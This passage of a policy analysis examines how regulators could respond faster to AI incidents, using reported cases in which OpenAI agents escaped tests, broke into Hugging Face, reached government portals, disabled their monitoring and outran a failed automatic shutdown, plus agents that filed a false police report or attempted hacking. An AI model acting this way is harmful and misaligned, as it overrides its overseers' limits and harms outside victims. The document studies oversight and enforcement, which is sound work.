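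Euractiv presents this as a failure to follow the EU's rules, but accepts that the AI Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. If OpenAI's account is right, the company probably had no duty to report. But OpenAI made this judgment itself, and the AI Office could question it only because outsiders had found the incident. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly and reporting only its most serious cases.

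The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the same problem in November. She said OpenAI and Anthropic had sent incident reports, but these did not give the Commission an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she added that developers, not only these two, sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If so, even the count of 80 is too low, because it covers only what OpenAI has noticed.

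The Australian case shows how hard it is to say why a warning was late. OpenAI's agents got into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency that delivers health and social payments, and reached non-public files. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands*. According to California's complaint, the agents accessed Australian government sites in June. If the 84 days are counted from that access, OpenAI gave notice between 24 August and 22 September.

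Neither account gives the date OpenAI discovered the access. If it did so during the wider search that followed the Hugging Face break-in, at least three weeks passed before anyone at OpenAI knew, and the company then waited at most nine weeks to tell the agency. If somebody at OpenAI noticed at once, the company waited the full twelve weeks. Better monitoring would shorten the delay before discovery, while a legal deadline can shorten only the delay between discovery and notification. None of the four reporting laws would have required OpenAI to warn Services Australia, since they direct reports to authorities rather than victims.

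On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with American government websites, including two run by the financial markets regulator. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI did not consider any of this a breach. On the same day, it confirmed 53 cases in which images from ChatGPT users had ended up on public image-hosting sites. The American definitions do not cover leaks of this sort, but the EU's might if the leak broke an obligation protecting Europeans' privacy.

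Altman said that week that OpenAI had not been as fast as it would have liked. He explained that it had an enormous volume of agent logs to understand and was working with the organisations affected. Those are reasonable grounds for taking longer to explain the incident, but a poor excuse for delaying a warning, because a single sentence is enough for a victim to start checking its systems. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law could require a simple notice first and the details later when a full report would interfere with containing an incident.

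Detection can be quick when monitoring is running. Tom's Hardware reports that in the escape of 20 September, OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. The public knew about the incident within about five days.

A lower reporting threshold would also give regulators more work. Cebrian and colleagues, two of whom work at the Commission's research centre, simulated a supervisor who receives about 42 reports a month from ordinary users, organised testers and experts. Handling the most dangerous risks first reduced high-impact risks more than handling reports in order of arrival, but it could neglect the problems that ordinary users reported, which could discourage them from reporting. Although the simulation depends on assumptions about the number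 and severity of reports, it suggests that a regulator's choice of which reports to answer affects what people report later.

### Why confess?

Companies usually decide whether to report an ambiguous failure before anyone else knows about it. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how reducing the penalty for those who confess can encourage confession without weakening deterrence.

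Suppose ten developers each have a failure that carries a $10 million fine, and the authorities discover 30% of unreported failures. A developer that stays silent then pays $3 million on average. If a developer that reports must pay the full $10 million, none will report. The authorities discover three of the ten failures, collect $30 million and learn nothing about the other seven.

Now suppose developers who report pay only $2.9 million. Reporting is slightly cheaper than silence, so all ten report. The authorities learn about every case and collect $29 million. On average, each failure costs its developer almost as much as before, so the incentive to prevent failures hardly changes.

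Kaplow and Shavell identify two gains from such a scheme. The state spends less on investigation, because it only has to look for offenders who did not report. People who dislike risk also benefit, because a small but certain penalty replaces the chance of a large one. Applied to AI, the scheme would also be faster, because a developer that has admitted a failure could pay within weeks, without a long dispute over what happened.

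However, a long delay before sanctions reduces how much the state can charge those who report. If the fine for silence comes two years later and the developer discounts future costs at 20% a year, the $3 million is equivalent to only about $2.1 million today. A developer that cares only about money would then reject the $2.9 million offer.

Fines may also be the smallest part of the cost of reporting. Let L be what a developer loses from lawsuits and departing customers if a failure becomes known, S the extra fine for having kept silent, and p the chance that silence is discovered. Assume that reporting itself carries no fine. Reporting costs L, while silence costs p × (L + S) on average, so the developer reports only if

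S > L × (1 − p) / p

If L is $20 million, the fine for silence has to be larger than the amount in the table.

| Chance that silence is discovered | Fine for silence needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | $46.7 million |
| 50% | $20 million |
| 90% | $2.2 million |

With California's $1 million maximum fine, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 95%. Raising the chance of discovery from 30% to 90% reduces the necessary fine by about 95%. The alternative is to reduce L, the developer's loss from reporting, by keeping reports confidential or limiting how officials and plaintiffs may use them.

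California's lawsuit will probably affect how developers estimate L. KPBS reports that the state drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control has become one of the best-known lines in the complaint. A rival's lawyers may conclude that giving a regulator a number is dangerous. But the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, so they could equally conclude that the worst choice is for a company to disclose only part of what it knows. Arnold and Llerena worry that as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

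### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

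In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration offered limited immunity to people who reported safety problems. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System has received well over a million reports.

NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the FAA may not use the report to punish the person who sent it. A pilot who files within ten days of a violation can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it from someone else, though the FAA may still record the violation.

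The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and pilots cannot use it to avoid a penalty if the FAA has found them in violation within the previous five years. The system is therefore mostly for near misses and honest mistakes. The American AI laws collect hardly any near misses, so they leave out most of the events this kind of protection was designed for.

Pilots also have a selfish reason to report. Air traffic controllers or radar may already have recorded the mistake, and filing a report takes little effort and can protect the pilot from a penalty. In AI, outsiders often cannot see what happens inside a test. A developer that expects an unreported incident to stay hidden gains little from a promise of leniency, as the formula shows when p is small.

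The five-year rule would also suit a company poorly. A pilot may make one serious mistake in several years, but OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 losses of control. If a violation found in the first case ended OpenAI's protection, the company would have no reason to report the rest voluntarily. The FAA's separate programme for airlines is a closer model. An airline can avoid a fine if it reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA discovers it, stops the violation at once and carries out a repair plan that the FAA accepts.

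### Does protection remove the deterrent?

If reporting a failure cancelled every penalty, a developer could run a careless test, report it when it went wrong and carry on. In the example of ten developers, the average penalty for a failure would fall from $3 million to nothing. Apart from avoiding damage to its business, a developer would then have little financial reason to pay for precautions.

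The state can instead fine developers for not reporting, as SB 53 already does, though its fine is too small. This encourages reporting but doesn't make developers more careful, because they can avoid the fine by reporting. They need another financial reason to prevent failures. Kaplow and Shavell propose reducing the penalty for those who report, rather than waiving it. A state can also fine careless practices directly, through process duties.

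Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company that promptly reports and corrects a violation can avoid most or all of the punitive part of its fine, but the agency can still collect the money the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious actual harm. A similar rule for AI would reduce or waive the penalty for a failure that a developer reported, but recover the money it had saved by not isolating its tests. This would remove much of the reward for carelessness, although the value of a few weeks' head start may be hard to calculate.

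The audit policy excludes serious harm from its protection. If protection ends once a failure becomes serious, a developer will be most reluctant to report the cases that matter most. But a state that forgave serious failures would have to explain this to the victims. The least bad compromise may be to protect reports of near misses generously and severely penalise developers for hiding actual harm, which is harder to keep secret because somebody has suffered it.

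### The incentive not to look

Leniency for developers that report failures works only if they know about the failures. A company that expects every failure it finds to cause it trouble can protect itself by looking for them less carefully.

Suppose a developer has ten failures a year and outsiders would discover one of them. Good monitoring would find eight, and outsiders would discover a tenth of the other two. The company must report every failure it finds, and each failure the authorities learn about costs it $5 million. It expects to pay $5 million a year without monitoring and $41 million with it, plus the cost of the monitors. The company will therefore monitor only if it gains more than $36 million a year from finding and fixing its failures early.

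A developer that finds a failure and hides it takes a risk, because logs and messages showing what its staff knew may later reach a court, so it is safer never to collect the evidence. Economists have long recognised this problem in other industries. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), Arlen argued that holding companies liable for their employees' crimes may lead them to monitor less, because monitoring can reveal crimes that the company then has to pay for.

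Arnold and Llerena, writing for LawAI, warn that companies have a reason to skip risk assessments for dangerous behaviour, or do them less rigorously, if they must report only what the assessments find and the law sets no minimum standard for them. Arnold and Llerena recommend setting minimum requirements. They would also let companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that careful assessment doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. However, a regulator couldn't use an anonymous report to identify which company to visit.

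Under the environmental audit policy, regulators can waive the whole punitive part of a company's fine if it found its violation through a systematic audit, but only 75% of that part if it found the violation by chance. A similar rule for AI could reduce the fine more for a developer whose own monitoring had caught the escape.

It's hard to say how strongly this incentive affects AI developers. According to KPBS, OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. There is no public evidence that it limited monitoring to avoid finding problems, and the cost of monitoring is a simpler explanation. Anthropic's behaviour also counts against the theory, because it searched its old tests and published what it found, though nobody had accused it of anything.

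Developers also have some legal reasons to look for serious failures. The California Attorney General makes poor monitoring part of the case against OpenAI. If a court agrees, a developer could be liable for problems it should have noticed. The reporting laws don't go that far, because a developer's reporting deadline may never begin if it never gathers the facts.

### What employees can add

Employees may know about a failure their company has not reported, or about monitors it has switched off. Rules that protect whistleblowers make it more likely that people outside the company will find out.

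Even a small chance that each employee will report a failure can make discovery much more likely. Suppose outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering a failure, and each of the five engineers who know about it has an independent 10% chance of telling the authorities. The chance of discovery rises to 59%. If publicity would cost the developer $20 million, the fine needed to deter it from staying silent falls from $46.7 million to about $14 million. But the engineers' decisions are unlikely to be independent, because they share a manager and a workplace culture.

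SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them every month on what the company is doing about their report. The EU's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous tips in November 2025, and the EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

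California's special whistleblower protection is for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds test environments may not know whether this includes them. Protection also depends on what the employee reports. The state decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below its reporting threshold, so an employee who revealed something similar could not safely assume that it counted as a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law protects anyone who reasonably believes their employer is breaking the law, but a near miss may break no law.

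SB 53 does not provide rewards for whistleblowers. The American financial markets regulator pays people 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. SB 53's largest fine for a single violation is $1 million, which would not exceed that threshold. Even 30% of that fine would be small compared with what a senior AI researcher could lose by damaging their career, particularly if much of their pay is in shares of the company they are reporting.

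The company's attitude towards employees who raise concerns may matter more than the reward. KPBS reports that California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, though no court has tested the allegation. Employees also can't report an escape that nobody recorded, but they can report the lack of recording, which a regulator could act on before anything escapes.

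## What would bring the consequence closer to the conduct?

Lawmakers could let a regulator act on a near miss, a broken promise or a failed audit instead of waiting for an injury, and could give it quicker tools than a lawsuit. Insurers could charge developers for their risks in advance. But earlier grounds for action help only if someone acts on them. In 2026 a watchdog group twice accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI law, each time within two weeks of a model's release, and neither complaint appears to have led to public action.

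### Reporting failures that hurt nobody

The simplest change is to widen the definition of a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena, of LawAI, would base the duty to report on how much the government could learn from an event. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends adding near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.

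The present laws miss some recent failures. Four American nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes one AI agent that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and another that tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. Neither incident appears to have injured anyone, so the developers probably didn't have to report them to California.

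A wider reporting duty might have helped before the Hugging Face attack. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet. With a fifteen-day deadline, the state would have received a report by mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in, if staff had recognised the event as reportable. Officials would then have had to ask the right questions about it.

It is hard to decide what counts as a near miss. Almost any blocked escape attempt arguably qualifies, because it could have caused harm if the block had failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of such cases in 2026. A regulator that received 30,000 reports a year and spent an hour on each would need about 17 full-time staff just to read them.

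A threshold based on what the model did would be easier to apply than one based on what might have happened. Developers could file a separate report each time an agent entered an outside system without permission, reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be offline, or switched off its monitoring. They could report blocked attempts as a total, perhaps in the internal-risk summaries that large developers already send California every three months. A sudden rise in the total would still be a warning. Judging by OpenAI's 80 losses of control, the largest developers might file dozens of separate reports a year.

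Outsiders could report near misses too. California's reporting channel is already open to the public, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but it covers only critical safety incidents. If it also covered near misses, the researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki could have used it.

However, increasing the number of reports won't necessarily improve their quality. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that there are no agreed standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents. They want states to develop such standards and make reporting cheaper. Near-miss reporting would also need protections for people who report candidly, like those in aviation.

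### Letting somebody else find the cause

A developer that investigates itself can choose which questions to ask. OpenAI did allow METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack, and they published their findings 36 days after OpenAI announced the attack. OpenAI's releases are about nine weeks apart, so an outside investigation can be fast enough to influence the next release.

The investigation was voluntary, though, and OpenAI controlled access. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked the company whether it had withheld anything from the investigators, why it had given them data for only a limited period, and whether the data covered the German wiki. The questions don't prove that OpenAI hid anything, but they show how little an outsider can conclude from an investigation whose limits the company set.

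GovAI recommends compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU has no such requirement, even though OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack there. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, called for an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents as early as 2024.

GovAI would also specify which data developers must preserve and require a more reliable way to identify whose agent did something. Most importantly, developers would have to write a plan to fix the failure, someone would check that they had carried it out, and the rest of the industry would learn from it. These steps address the weakness of a plain reporting duty, which a developer can satisfy without changing anything.

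The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month and its full explanation a year or more later. If an investigator of AI incidents did the same, other developers could check their own systems while the analysis continued. American courts can't use the board's reports as evidence in damages suits, and legislators could give AI incident investigations similar protection.

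Unlike a crashed aircraft, an AI model may mislead the people investigating it. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to do so, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. Investigators therefore can't rely on a model's own account of why it acted. Server logs, network records and staff messages are better evidence, if the model couldn't have altered them. OpenAI found in October that its internal agents could disable monitoring, so a rule on preserving data should also require developers to store it where their agents can't reach it.

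### Punishing a broken promise

Under SB 53, California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework even if no incident has occurred. This part of the law had its first public test five weeks after the law took effect.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording of its safety framework was "ambiguous", and that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said its tests and internal experts had found that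 this model couldn't.

OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model was already the best in the world at working independently, and that the company should have clarified its rules before the release. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

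The September complaint was simpler. In May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out risk tiers for four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The company said it would assign each new model a tier for each danger. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

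OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its Preparedness Framework, an older document that it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer framework explained how its practices matched legal requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, which had just occurred at Hugging Face.

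The September allegation looks stronger because anyone can check whether the tiers were in the published safety reports, whereas the February dispute depends on how to read a sentence and whether a model has an ability that nobody can measure well. OpenAI may still have assigned the tiers privately, and a court would have to decide whether the framework obliged it to publish them. A good-faith defence might help the company with some of the claims. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025), SB 53 exempts statements about compliance that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. On that description, the exemption does not cover a failure to follow the framework.

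Neither complaint appears to have led to enforcement. When Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) referred to Hugging Face and other cybersecurity incidents but did not mention the missing tiers. His November complaint does accuse the company of failing to follow its own internal policies, but the introduction connects that failure to the security of the company's tests. As far as the public can tell, the state objected to broken promises only after an incident. An investigation of the February complaint may have been under way in private, but other developers could not have taken warning from it.

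Even if the Midas Project is right about all four releases, the maximum fines would total only $4 million. But the complaints show that a process duty can apply far more often than an incident penalty. They concern four releases by one company in seven months, and no official publicly confirmed any incident that met California's definition during that time.

Because companies write the frameworks themselves, stricter enforcement may lead them to promise less. Gallagher gives an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for legal compliance. Gallagher says this framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the company's more detailed safety policy remained voluntary. In February Anthropic also dropped that policy's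 central promise, to pause development if it could not meet its safety standards.

Enforcement can also distort how a company measures danger. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had given in, but a fine would add to the pressure. OpenAI's defence in February depended on this kind of judgement about what its model couldn't do.

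Gallagher proposes that someone other than the companies write the minimum standards. In American accounting, an independent board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board, so no company chooses the rules its auditors apply. OpenAI has itself argued that California's law should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026). A smaller step would be to list facts that every framework must commit a developer to publish, such as whether it confirmed before each hacking test that the environment was offline.

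### Auditors who visit and evaluators who stay

Someone has to check whether a company's published facts are true. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to obtain an independent audit every year.

A yearly audit will find a breach about six months after it happens on average, if breaches are equally likely at any time of year. By then, a developer at OpenAI's pace will have released roughly three more models. The attorney general would need more time after that to bring a case. But a developer knows when the auditor is coming, which gives it a reason to fix its practices beforehand, although it may let them slip again afterwards.

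Gallagher mainly worries that an audit proves little if the standard requires little. She writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its legal framework, because the company designed the framework to be easy to pass. Auditors may also be lenient with the developers that hire them. A state could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer for the work.

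Embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working within a company, would be much quicker because they observe training and testing as they happen. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting them, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An evaluator with full access might notice a badly isolated test before it began, which none of the reporting laws could do.

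The companies could, however, withdraw these promises when they became inconvenient. The White House accord that six technology companies signed that month is also voluntary. It commits them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. If an evaluator's contract allows them to report a problem only to the company, the company can overrule them as it can its own staff. A law that guaranteed evaluators access and let them report directly to a regulator would solve much of this, though evaluators who share an office with a company's engineers for years may come to see the risks as the engineers do.

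### Ordering a developer to stop

The Cruise suspension showed that an order can change a company's conduct within days. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission has a similar power over the most capable AI models. It may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that refuses.

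The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding. This could be the most useful part of the article, because a company could agree within weeks to isolate its tests properly, without years of litigation over whether it had broken the law.

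The power is slower in practice than it looks, since the Commission took more than three months to send its specific questions about the break-ins. An order to withdraw a product would also not have affected the models that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to sell them. The Commission would need the power to stop a training run or a test, and it is unclear whether the Act grants it.

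American authorities mostly have to ask a judge for an order. California is seeking court orders against OpenAI, and a suit by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits seeks only court orders against its five defendants. The nonprofits have the advantage of challenging the whole industry at once, which partly answers OpenAI's complaint that the state has singled it out. But private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must show that they themselves lost money or property, which may be hard for charities whose computers were not attacked.

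Governor Newsom has also ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, CBS News reports. A reliable one would let a developer obey a stop order at once, but shutdown mechanisms can fail, as OpenAI's automatic one did during the escape of 20 September.

### Small fines that grow

Automatic fines would suit breaches that can be identified without judgement, such as a late report or a missing risk tier. Enforcement researchers, rather than AI policy groups, have made the main case for them. In experiments, frequent small fines deterred people better than rare large ones, and American pollution regulators make their fines more effective by raising them for repeat offenders.

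Imagine a fine of $100,000 for the first week of a breach, which doubles every week until the developer corrects it. The total after w weeks is

$100,000 × (2^w − 1)

| Weeks without a correction | Total owed |
|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 |
| 4 | $1.5 million |
| 9 | $51.1 million |

A company that corrected an honest mistake at once would barely notice the cost. One that ignored the breach until its next release, nine weeks later, would owe slightly more than the $50 million a year that proper isolation costs in the earlier example. Under this schedule, the penalty would exceed SB 53's $1 million limit within a month, without anyone having to prove that the company was malicious.

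New York's and Illinois's daily fines for faulty paperwork cover only simple breaches, and a developer could file every form on time while running dangerous tests. Lawmakers could attach such fines to facts closer to the danger, such as whether monitoring was running during a test and how long staff took to acknowledge an alert. An official would need access to the company's records to check these facts. Developers would be entitled to a hearing, so the fines could never be fully automatic, but if a company appealed and lost, its fine could include the days spent on the appeal.

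### Making developers pay for what nearly happened

Courts normally compensate victims for the harm they suffered, which may be a tiny part of the harm that a developer risked. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. He calls these cases near misses, although somebody must still have suffered a harm that a court can compensate.

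Because of the judgment-proof problem, Weil would collect for the risk of a catastrophe in these smaller cases, while the developer still exists and has money. In simplified form:

punitive damages = (chance of catastrophe × harm it would cause) / chance of a near miss

Suppose a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss of the same kind. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million. If a court awarded $10 billion after each near miss, the developer's expected payment would also be $100 million. Anthropic has enough cash to pay $10 billion but could not pay $1 trillion.

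The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure. The right award is $1 billion if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, but $100 billion if it is 1 in 1,000, and each side would find experts to support its figure. The American constitution is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be acceptable. If the victim of a near miss lost $5 million, an award of $10 billion would be 2,000 times as much. Such awards might stand a better chance if legislators expressly authorised them, but courts could still strike them down.

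These awards would also come late, because lawsuits take years. Weil would therefore combine them with compulsory liability insurance, so that developers pay for the risk beforehand. Suppose that isolating a test environment cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million incident from 15% to 5%, and that the developer would be liable for all of it. The insurer's expected costs fall by $50 million a year, and it could cut the premium by roughly that much. The developer's managers would see the saving in this year's budget, even if no incident happened.

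Insurers would need to know how likely incidents are, and a handful of developers with few serious failures provide little data for estimating this. Near-miss reports would help, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident data. As Shavell showed, insurers must also be able to observe how careful their customers are, so they would probably need their own inspectors. California generally forbids insurers to pay punitive damages, so the state would have to change this rule before premiums could reflect the awards that Weil wants.

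### The options side by side

An asterisk marks a rough estimate inferred from the cases and dates above, not a published figure.

| Option | Trigger | Likely frequency | Sanction lag, or time to the first consequence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reports | An agent enters an outside system, escapes a test or disables monitoring | Dozens a year at the largest developers* | 3 to 15 days to a report, under existing state deadlines; no penalty for the event | Too many reports if the threshold is vague |
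| Independent investigation | A serious incident or near miss | A few a year across the industry* | One to two months to first findings* | Depends on access and on logs that the model couldn't alter |
| Penalties for process breaches | A developer breaks its framework or a legal duty | Several a year at a large developer* | Days to a complaint; a year or more to a fine* | Companies write their own promises |
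| Yearly audit | The calendar | Once a year | About six months to discovery*; longer to a fine | Weak standards |
| Embedded evaluators | Anything they see at work | Continuous | Days* | Voluntary, with no power to stop work |
| Stop orders | A breach or a grave risk | Less than once a year* | Weeks at best; several months at the Commission's pace in 2026* | A mistake is very costly |
| Escalating fines | A breach that anyone can verify | Several a year at first, then fewer* | One to four weeks* | Misses dangers that need judgement |
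| Punitive damages for near misses | A modest harm that could have been a catastrophe | One every year or two* | Several years* | Rests on a disputed probability |
| Compulsory insurance | Renewal of the policy | Once a year | None, because the premium comes first | Insurers lack data |

### The case against acting early

A regulator that acts before anyone is hurt will sometimes act against a developer that has done nothing dangerous. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 tests are dangerous, and an alarm catches 90% of those but also goes off in 5% of safe tests. It will flag 9 dangerous tests and about 50 safe ones, so roughly 85% of the alarms will be false. Such errors are a serious objection to stop orders, because two weeks without sales would cost OpenAI about $1.9 billion at its current run rate, and officials who wrongly issued one order would hesitate to issue another. False alarms matter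 much less when the response causes little disruption. A regulator could start by halting a single test, much as OpenAI's own staff should pause work after a grave alert that they can't quickly dismiss.

Trivial reports are mainly a problem for near-miss reporting. Staff may stop reading carefully, and a developer could hide one alarming case among hundreds of trivial ones. The volume would fall if developers reported each escape separately but gave only totals for blocked attempts. Governments could also avoid making developers report the same event several times. California's emergency office may accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

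Nearly every option needs skilled officials, and few governments have them. The California Attorney General's complaint against a single developer lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta. Staff shortages hamper independent investigations and process penalties most, because each case requires people who understand both the technology and the law. Audits and insurance pass much of the work to private firms, but someone still has to check those firms. Fines for easily verified breaches need the fewest people, which is a good reason to begin with them.

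Rules may also become fixed before anyone knows which precautions work. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Gallagher cites, thinks SB 53's lack of prescribed standards is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to choose the best ones. This objection applies most to detailed process duties and automatic fines, since a developer might keep paying for an outdated safeguard just to avoid a fine. Gallagher concedes that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards. She points to Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal that a government set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. No such institution exists yet for AI. Ball's objection applies much less to near-miss reports and investigations, because they produce the evidence that later rules would need.

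Finally, strict rules could push work to places without them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A rule that applies to every model on sale in the EU is hard to escape, because a company can't easily give up European customers. It could much more easily move an internal test, which needs only computers and a few engineers. Bans on particular kinds of training or testing are therefore the easiest to avoid by moving, unless a government requires any model sold at home to have been tested safely, wherever the testing took place.

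Danger can also move to developers that the laws don't cover. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads, according to Matias and Zhang. They argue that laws should consider how independently an AI system acts and which tools it can use, as well as how much computing power went into training it. Even a prompt penalty on frontier developers would not reach someone who downloads a model and releases such a worm.
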